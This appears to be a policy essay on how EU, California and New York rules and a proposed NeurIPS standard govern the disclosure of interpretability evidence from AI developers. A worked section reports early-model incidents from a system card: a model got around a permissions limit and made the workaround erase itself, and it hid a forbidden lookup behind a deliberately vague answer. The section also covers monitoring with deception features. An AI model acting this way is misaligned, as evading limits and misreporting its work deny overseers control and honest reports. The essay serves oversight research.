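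Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for judging the model's risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all results of evaluations that are relevant to understanding those risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored them
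- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- a high-level description of the architecture, and the system prompt.

The company can't redact this report unless national security law requires it to. If it is acting in good faith, it can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends the justification straight away. People could then be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the results behind the decision to release it.

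The public gets just a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may remove anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. The rule on summaries doesn't require it to explain what it removed.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets companies choose their evaluation methods. Its examples include question sets, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people, but not analysis of activations. However, evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art", and the safety chapter lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk. If researchers came to agree that testing for hidden deception requires looking inside a model, a company that never looked might fail to comply with the Code.

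Once a company relies on a feature, the reporting rules probably cover the evidence from it. The Code broadly defines a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk, and it names deception as one way people might lose control of a model. In the invented case, the developer would have to report the clean result and the four alarms, because all five results are relevant. This would largely prevent selective reporting, though only the AI Office would benefit.

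Five samples would tell the Office very little about a test with 2,000 prompts. If the developer had misreported 1% of the scores, the chance of finding a false one among five random samples would be

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

compared with about 95% for the 300 prompts in the earlier example. The Office can request a larger sample, but it has to think of doing so. It is less clear that the developer would have to hand over the feature vector. Evaluations must be reproducible, and the Code gives the secure release of data and code to the AI Office as one way to show this. A successful reproduction by an independent third party is another.

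The developer would also have to revise its report if later research materially undermined the test, for instance by showing that the feature is often inactive in models that deceive. For ten years after release, it must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for the AI Office.

This depends on the Office having staff who can judge the evidence. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and for faster recruitment of technical specialists. A regulator without interpretability researchers might accept the developer's account of the feature because nobody there could challenge it.

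### When outside evaluators may see activations

The Code also requires companies to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless it is similar in safety to an earlier one or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. They receive "as appropriate" access to activations and other technical details, along with relevant training data and past results. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

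The words "as appropriate" could let a company refuse deeper access, and the company has to consider the security risks of granting it. But the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose. If the purpose is to check a claim about activations, an evaluator needs either the activations or a tool that reads them. The evaluator would also have to agree to protect commercial secrets.

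Evaluators who study the model after its release have a narrower right of access. The Code gives them the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning, but it doesn't mention activations. Their right to publish is stronger, because a company can't delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

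### What California lets developers redact

California relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

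The law doesn't mention interpretability, and many interpretability findings have nothing to do with the catastrophic risks it covers. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A feature linked to deceiving developers could be relevant to whether a model evades control, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

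Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. "Scaling Monosemanticity", Templeton et al.'s paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, gives safety and competition together as the reasons for a list of omissions. That explanation would probably be too vague in a document covered by SB 53.

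However, this rule applies only to redactions. The report has to contain summaries, and a summary need not state how many analyses a team ran or which layer it examined. A developer that never includes those facts has nothing to redact, and so nothing to explain. In the invented case, the developer could print one sentence about its deception feature and leave out everything else without giving a reason. The law also gives no agency a routine right to read the redacted information that a developer keeps, although the state's Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

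SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that cited one clean analysis and omitted four alarms might well break this rule, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith, for example because it had found that a faulty tool caused the alarms. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it.

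The ban could also discourage disclosure. It applies to what a company states, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the feature out of the system card. The public would learn less about the company's research, but would no longer be given a reassuring claim that nobody could check.

The state might still learn of the alarms. A developer must report an incident within 15 days if a model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An active feature alone would probably not qualify, because it doesn't show that the model did anything. Employees who assess these risks can also report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and their contracts can't forbid it. The public can't obtain either kind of report through a records request.

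### How the rules apply to the invented system card

The table gives the most natural reading of the two sets of rules for a developer that has signed the EU Code and releases its model in California.

| Item | Must the AI Office see it? | Must Californians see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The clean result | Yes, as part of the justification and the test results | Yes, in summary, if it belongs to the company's assessment of catastrophic risk |
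| The four alarms | Yes, if they are relevant to a systemic risk | Only in summary, if they belong to that assessment, or if omitting them would make the card misleading |
| The 2,000 prompts and scores | At least five random samples, and more on request | No |
| The layer and the threshold | Probably, because the report must explain how the company ran and scored the test | No |
| The feature vector | Perhaps, if the Office needs it to reproduce the test | No |

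The EU rules give a regulator much of the evidence but give the public little of it. California's rules give the public a published report and some explanation of its redactions, but they don't require any official body to check the evidence behind the report.

### Audits, New York and the White House Accord

SB 53 might have provided such a check, but legislators removed its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. In September 2026, California adopted two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 draft of SB 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Such rules can make auditors more trustworthy, but neither draft gave auditors a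 right to see a model's activations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, among other things. The state could request a copy with redactions only where federal law required them. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. In the invented case, the developer would have had to record the layer, the threshold and the prompts, but not publish them. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

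Such laws also apply before a model goes on sale. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to plan for the risks of using their own models internally. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, findings about a model's internals may be some of the best evidence a developer has, and the public may not know the model exists. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of these internal risk assessments, every three months by default, but keeps the summaries confidential.

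The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company's auditor under the Accord could ask to see the deception feature and the four alarms, but the company could refuse without legal penalty.

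### Should companies have to disclose how they use interpretability?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei suggested that governments could require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies would then learn from one another, and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to scan a model for problems much as a doctor uses an MRI, but he thought it too early to make such scans compulsory because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

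Five months later, California adopted the general part of this idea in SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety practices but leaves out interpretability. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had suggested transparency rules of this kind to the state.

Even a duty to disclose might push companies towards an immature method. A company could comply by stating that it doesn't use interpretability, but if customers and officials held that answer against it, the company might adopt tools that work no better than cheaper tests. The results for automated auditors reported by Barez and colleagues make this risk plausible. Amodei expected reliable diagnosis to take five to ten years, although Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027. A rule that treats all methods alike avoids this problem. The EU Code, for instance, requires companies to report the evidence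 they relied on, whatever kind it is.

A disclosure rule might also let a company gain a reputation for safety by filling its report with striking demonstrations, such as a model that describes itself as a bridge, without having tested for anything dangerous. Amodei's essay describes a more informative exercise, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several teams found it, some making productive use of interpretability tools. Because an exercise like this can fail publicly, it is harder to use for show, especially if the company must report every attempt. But the essay doesn't compare these teams with others that had no such tools, so it can't show how much the tools helped.

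Amodei also has a commercial interest in the proposal. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage over its competitors. A company that invests heavily in the field would look good under a rule that made everyone report on it. This doesn't make the rule bad, and he urged his rivals to invest more too.

A more serious weakness is that the proposal concerns a company's practices, not the evidence for a particular claim. The developer in the invented case could comply by truthfully writing that it examines features linked to deception before every release, without mentioning the four alarms.

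## Which details may fairly be withheld, and which should be reported anyway?

The laws settle only a few of these omissions, so developers usually decide for themselves what to leave out of a paper or system card. Outsiders can judge each decision by asking four questions.

1. Would publishing the item cause a specific harm? The developer should be able to say who would suffer and how, for example a customer whose conversation would appear in print. A general appeal to safety or competition is not enough.
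2. Would withholding the item prevent that harm? It wouldn't if outsiders can already get it, as they could get the width of some OpenAI models in 2024.
3. Would a smaller restriction work as well? The developer might remove one name, give a layer as a fraction of the model's depth, wait until it has fixed a flaw, or show the item to a reviewer in confidence.
4. Does a public claim about safety depend on the item?

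A company can withhold an item for a weak reason if no safety claim depends on it. For example, Anthropic can withhold the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge feature just because releasing it would be a nuisance. If a company tells the public that a model is safe partly because of what a feature did, it needs a much better reason to withhold anything relevant to that claim. Even a very good reason for secrecy does not make the evidence stronger, so the company should claim less when no independent person can examine the evidence.

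Outsiders lack the information to answer these questions, so the developer has to. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies in a race may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform. Limits on access, which companies commonly justify by citing trade secrecy, privacy and security, make such misrepresentation easier.

A team should report how many analyses it ran, because publishing that number harms nobody. A feature's exact layer is a harder case, because it can help reveal how many layers the model has, which outsiders may have no easy way to measure. But most readers only need to know roughly where the feature is, such as two-thirds of the way through the model, and a reviewer can see the exact layer.

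### A proposal with three levels of disclosure

In May 2026, four computer scientists at Oxford University proposed a similar rule for research papers in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, addressed to a leading machine-learning conference. They complain of an "evidential inversion". Researchers in most of machine learning disclose more when a claim matters more, but they often disclose less in safety research on the most advanced models. Anyone can usually get the code, weights and test images behind an ordinary image-recognition result, while a developer may publish no traceable method for its conclusion that its model poses little systemic risk.

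Two audits of public documents lend this some support. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports, and judged 38.1% of them well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, tried to verify 61 claims by 12 developers using only the information released with them, and could directly verify 21%. Each audit used its own scoring scheme, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Mahule's gap between safety claims and claims overall is in the direction the Oxford team describes, but much smaller than their contrast suggests.

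The proposed rule covers published claims about the safety or control of a highly capable model that are likely to influence regulation, standards or purchasing. A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or if the paper reports tests of dangerous abilities such as autonomous hacking. A test result, such as a score of 80%, is covered only if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue that the model is fit for release, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

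By that standard, the rule doesn't cover the bridge feature but does cover an argument for releasing Claude because its deception features stayed inactive. It's less clear whether the rule covers a paper that measures strategic deception and draws no conclusion. The team's decision rule seems to exclude such a paper, but they also say that reporting any test for strategic deception brings a paper into scope.

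Authors would assign each claim to a tier, and public disclosure is the default.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise the risk of misuse or cause security, privacy or legal problems | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes for it, the exact model version, instructions for rerunning the test | Whatever the evidence ordinarily supports |
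| Controlled | Release would create a material risk, but confidential review is feasible | The evidence, to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary, the reasons for redactions and the reviewers' statement of scope, to everyone | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Claim-restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim, the reasons for restricting it, and why the other tiers would not work | Context or description, but not a decision to release |

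A paper whose main result depended on a claim in the most restricted tier would not be suitable as an empirical safety paper at the conference.

Authors would also attach a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, the tier they want, and the uncertainties. The scope has to identify the model version they tested, whether they ran the test offline or in live use, and which surrounding components were present. Numerical claims need a margin of uncertainty. Reviewers could challenge the tier. A panel of five to seven people would examine evidence about deception, hacking, weapons or systemic-risk thresholds, and a single expert could sign off on less hazardous material. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words that sets out any caveats.

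The team illustrates this with an invented paper about chemical, biological and nuclear questions. The panel reviews the paper's claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The claim that training raised refusals on a public test from 71% to 94% is fully public. The paper also reports, only as context, that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents. The panel finds the threshold claim adequately supported within its scope, but notes that the automated judge disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that nobody tested whether the model detected that it was being evaluated. The second caveat could undermine the whole result, so if the company later repeated the claim in an advertisement, it should include that caveat.

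The conference would phase this in over three years. It would start with the inventory, then pilot confidential review for at most five papers per cycle. In the third year, accepted papers would carry one of three labels ("Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim") and sanctions would begin. Authors who justified their tier poorly would have to revise. If they refused a reclassification, the conference would mark down the claim in the review summary and label the paper "Restricted Claim". It would reject a paper outright if its authors requested confidential treatment in bad faith, and could refer the worst cases to its code-of-conduct process.

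### Would it work?

The proposal seems to have drawn no published reply, and the main objections in print are five that the Oxford team answers itself. The first is that the most important safety tests are too dangerous to release. The tiers deal with this reasonably well, since hospital ethics boards and classified research programmes already review material that the public never sees. Another is that a laboratory test may not predict what a model does in use. The team replies that a scope statement at least makes that uncertainty visible.

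Companies might also respond by publishing elsewhere. The team expects them to stay because peer review gives their claims a legitimacy that a corporate website does not. It adds that a laboratory's inability to satisfy even confidential review "is information about the claim". This reply is weak for interpretability, because Anthropic self-published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, the Haiku graphs and the Mythos Preview audit, where no conference can impose conditions. A stricter conference might therefore lose some of the papers that reviewers can now question.

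The loss may be small, though, because a company that only wants to publish a finding can delete the sentence arguing that the finding supports release. The conference would still get the finding, and readers would lose only an unsupported reassurance. But the company could then make the same argument in a blog post, citing the peer-reviewed paper, and the conference could do little about it.

The time and equipment required are a more serious problem than they appear from the team's estimate. The team expects the five-paper pilot to take 200 to 300 hours, or 40 to 60 hours per paper, which is roughly six to twelve hours for each panel member. In that time a reviewer could rerun a probe, read a log of abandoned analyses and try some new prompts, but could not train a new dictionary. METR and Redwood Research needed six days on site and a lot of help from AI agents to investigate a single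 incident at OpenAI. The estimate also leaves out the secure computers, which the team expects a partner such as a national AI safety institute to provide.

With only five places, the panel would need a way to choose. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a forum post from a group that repeats safety experiments, lists suitable criteria, including how much a paper influences policy or laboratory practice, how much other research depends on it, and how likely it seems to fail replication.

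Enforcement would also be difficult. NeurIPS (2026) already says in its handbook that submissions should include enough information to reproduce the results, and it can revoke a paper's publication status for ethical violations. But NeurIPS (2026) also reminds reviewers in its guidelines for evaluation papers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. A panel can also inspect only the log it receives, so it may never learn of an analysis the team left out.

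Finally, reviewers could leak the evidence or be too close to the company. The team would log all access to it and bar anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years from reviewing. These rules should help, although METR, one of the suggested hosts, already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

NeurIPS has adopted a milder measure. Its *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces an official track for reproducibility studies and calls a careful, well-documented failure to reproduce a result "a genuine contribution". But NeurIPS invites studies of papers from leading conferences and journals, so a study of a system card would not qualify.

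Despite these weaknesses, the idea that developers should claim less when they keep more of their evidence private is sound, and they can adopt it immediately without a conference's involvement. *Reproducibility* (2025) makes the related argument that weak standards leave policymakers with too much noise to tell which risks deserve priority.

### Verdicts on twelve items

The table applies the four questions to a proprietary model that is still on sale. "Confidential review" means an independent reviewer can use the item and publish a conclusion about it. "Withheld" means the developer may fairly keep the item to itself.

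| Item | Harm from publishing it | If the finding supports a release decision | If the research is exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layer | Helps reveal the model's depth | Confidential review; relative depth public | Withheld; relative depth public |
| Dictionary size | None | Public | Public |
| Feature vectors | Reveal the model's width | Confidential review | Withheld |
| Activations | Reveal the width; in bulk, allow imitation; may expose private text | Confidential review; scores on test prompts public; customers' conversations withheld | Withheld |
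| Code | May expose internal systems; costly to rewrite | Confidential review; method and settings public | Withheld; method and settings public |
| Probe parameters | May help attackers while the probe is in use | Confidential review | Withheld |
| Prompts tried | Some could help misuse | Public, including the number; dangerous prompts go to confidential review | Public for the examples shown, with an estimate of how many others the team tried |
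| Selection of examples | None | Public | Public |
| Failure rate | Embarrassment only | Public | Public, as an estimate if necessary |
| Null results | A detailed log could save rivals work | Totals public; log to confidential review | Public in outline |
| Comparison with simpler methods | None | Public | Public if the team made one; otherwise it should say it didn't |
| Fact and reason of each redaction | None, if the reason is general | Public | Public |

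Dictionary size gets the most lenient treatment of the technical numbers because it reveals little. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) notes that a dictionary is typically much larger than the model's width, and since researchers choose how much larger, the size doesn't reveal the width.

A developer that withholds activations can usually still publish the scores of a few features on, for example, 2,000 prompts, because each score is a single number that doesn't show the activations behind it. Readers could then see how close the scores came to the threshold, and a reviewer with access to the model could check that the developer had copied them correctly.

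File size is rarely an obstacle to confidential review. NeurIPS lets authors attach up to 100 megabytes of supporting material, which reviewers must keep confidential. A feature vector takes up about 16 kilobytes at the width of 4,096 assumed for Claude 3 Sonnet. A full dictionary would be thousands of times over the NeurIPS limit, so a reviewer would have to use it on the developer's own machines. Few companies would send even a small secret file to a conference's ordinary reviewers, which is why the Oxford team wants a special panel.

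Developers should report how their interpretability methods compare with simpler ones, because the comparison can change how readers should judge a finding. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested whether dictionary features in Gemma 2 27B separate deceptive text from honest text better than plain activations from the same layer. The features gave no clear improvement, and their average scores were generally equal or slightly lower. The main exception was a setting in which the model was under pressure to cause harm. Suppose a developer announces that its deception features caught 70% of known cases but omits that a basic probe on the same activations caught 75%. The 70% figure is accurate, but without the comparison, readers will think the features are more useful than they are.

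Developers should report how many of their methods found nothing, but they may fairly withhold the details of each attempt from the public. If a team tries twelve ways of finding hidden deception and nine find nothing, the public needs to know both numbers, but only a reviewer or a competitor has much use for the settings of all twelve.

A redaction notice, such as "feature vectors omitted to protect the model's design", takes so little effort that a developer should give one even for exploratory work. Public documents with gaps are now routine, so the quality of these notices matters more. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of its August risk report.

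### A worked case: concealment features in a system card

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that features linked to concealment were active while the model covered up its misbehaviour. Anthropic saw such cover-ups in a few rare cases, all with early versions of the model, and examined two. In one, the model got around a limit on its permissions and arranged for the workaround to erase itself. In the other, it accidentally found an answer it had been instructed not to look up. It submitted the answer without admitting this, and gave an uncertainty range wide enough to avoid suspicion.

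Features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" were active at these moments. In the second case, the card reports that no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that accidentally turned up the answer, and that they appeared only once it had the answer.

The card describes the method in some detail without exposing the model. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model and selected features that matched a list of concepts, some chosen in advance and others added after staff noticed them in transcripts. It flagged any session in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged sessions and removed uninteresting ones, and staff read the most worrying groups. Anthropic warns that the behaviour may not represent the final model.

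Some harmless additions would make the finding easier to judge. The method names the types of concept on the list but not the number of features, which affects how often the alarm goes off by chance. If a team watches eight unrelated features, and each exceeds its threshold in 1% of ordinary sessions, at least one will do so in

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%

of them. Readers also need to know how often the same features were active when nothing was wrong, and how often the model hid something while they were inactive.

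Readers also need to know where the labels came from. Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers generally ask a language model to identify what each feature's examples have in common. *DECODE* (2026) warns that these automated explanations can be unfaithful. If "strategic manipulation" really responds to any discussion of plans and obstacles, its activity during a cover-up is much weaker evidence of manipulation. Anthropic's own card shows how easy it is to read too much into a label. In a different session, secrecy-related features were active while the model worked around a safety filter, but the written explanations of its activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features responded to the act of circumventing a check, not to a belief that this was wrong.

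In both cover-ups, a careful reader would have noticed something suspicious from the transcript alone. The model's output described the first plan as "sneaky", and in the second case it included open reasoning about what level of precision would make an answer look implausible. The features therefore support what the text already suggested. They would be far more useful in a case where the text looked innocent, so a developer should report how many such cases it found.

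The card's steering tests, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a feature to see what changes, also don't settle whether the concealment features cause concealment. The clearest test involved a different feature, for unsafe and risky code. Anthropic found that strengthening it made the model refuse more often and search for passwords less. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model went about its task in ordinary ways. So nobody can assume from a feature's label whether strengthening it will make a behavior more or less likely.

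A fuller public version might read as follows. All the figures are invented.

> We searched 5,000 internal coding sessions with early versions of the model and found ten in which it broke a rule and hid this. We describe the two clearest. Before the search, we selected eight features from a dictionary of 30 million for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. At least one feature exceeded its threshold in seven of the ten sessions and in 385 of the other 4,990. A language model wrote the feature labels, and our staff tested each on 20 new texts. Reading the model's written reasoning alone would have revealed eight of the ten. We have not tested whether suppressing these features prevents concealment. We omit the exact layer and the feature vectors because they would reveal the model's dimensions, but an outside reviewer used both to recompute the scores.

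This contains no vector, activation or exact layer, and would be of little use to a rival. But a reader could work out that only seven of the 392 flagged sessions, about 2%, involved a cover-up, so an active feature is a reason to read a session, not proof of deception. The reader would also learn that the features missed three cases and that simply reading the sessions worked slightly better. A company might find these results disappointing, but none of its reasons for secrecy justifies withholding them.

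### Narrowing the claim when nobody outside may check

Suppose the company refuses to let any reviewer use the feature vectors. The effect differs among the claims that the card makes or that readers might be tempted to infer from it.

| Claim | What it depends on | What the company may still say |
|---|---|---|
| The model hid rule violations in two sessions | Transcripts | The same, with excerpts |
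| Concealment features were active at the time | The feature vectors, the labels and the threshold | "Our researchers report this; nobody outside has checked it" |
| These features can detect concealment | Rates of false alarms and missed cases, confirmed by a reviewer | "We are studying whether they can" |
| The final model does not conceal its actions | Evidence that the search would have found concealment | "We have not seen this behaviour in the sessions we read" |

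The last two claims are stronger than anything Anthropic wrote about these cases. It makes only the narrow claim that it has not observed the cover-up behaviour in the final version. It also offers the flagged training sessions as evidence that examining activations can be a useful way to monitor for misalignment. A company that relied on this safeguard to justify a release would need to show how often it fails.

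Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests finding the right wording by identifying the exact claim, what was tested, and the evidence that the test supports the claim. A company that writes "our monitoring detects deception" after testing eight features on early versions of one model is claiming much more than it tested.

A developer can narrow a claim without revealing anything sensitive. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it three days later to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. The correction made the report more accurate while giving attackers almost no useful information.

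A harder example from the Mythos Preview card concerns whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post, quotes the company's statement that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance. Anthropic based this partly on interviews with the people involved. It called this its most direct evidence, but acknowledged that it was harder to support publicly than other evidence because the research behind the gains was sensitive.

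Secrecy prevents a specific harm here, since a rival could use the advance. But a reviewer bound by confidentiality could interview the same people and read the same notes, so this is a case for confidential review. If the company refused, it could fairly say that the staff involved did not think AI had helped much, but it should not treat their opinion as settling the question when deciding what precautions the model needs.

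### Where exploratory research ends

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for when they start examining a model's internals, and requiring them to log every idea would discourage the work. The table therefore sets lighter requirements for exploratory research. It still requires researchers to report honestly how they chose their examples, because readers will otherwise assume a striking case is typical.

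The difficulty is that exploratory findings reach the press and policy debates. TechRadar reported on a series of posts by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, who described the concealment signals and said the company had investigated the model's internal mechanisms before its limited release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* then listed the features, which had been studied in two transcripts, among its evidence that controlling AI is becoming harder.

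The Oxford team would judge a claim by how people are likely to use it, whatever its authors intended. For a famous model, almost any finding about deception could then count as a safety claim. It seems fairer to apply the stricter standard when the developer itself uses a finding to justify a release, reassure customers or persuade officials. Otherwise, the developer can state in the paper, "We did not rely on this result in deciding to release the model." If it later relies on the result, it should supply the missing evidence then.

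Reasonable people will still disagree about some verdicts. Someone who thinks spies are likely to steal a leading model's weights may want to withhold feature vectors even from reviewers, and accept that the public claims must then be weaker. Someone who distrusts assessors whom the company selects and can restrict may want more of the evidence published. The Oxford panel would partly address that distrust, because the conference would choose its members.

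People also disagree about whether to publish test prompts because later models may train on them and learn to pass the test, a concern separate from misuse. A developer could publish half of the prompts and keep the rest for reviewers, although readers would then have to trust that the two halves were alike.

People also disagree about how much proof developers should publish for findings that make them look bad. A company has little reason to invent evidence that its own model cheats, and it might stop looking for such evidence if reporting it brought heavy demands for proof. This justifies some leniency about proof that the misbehaviour occurred. But the company can also use the finding to advertise its skill at catching misbehaviour, and to support that claim it should have to publish its false alarms and missed cases.
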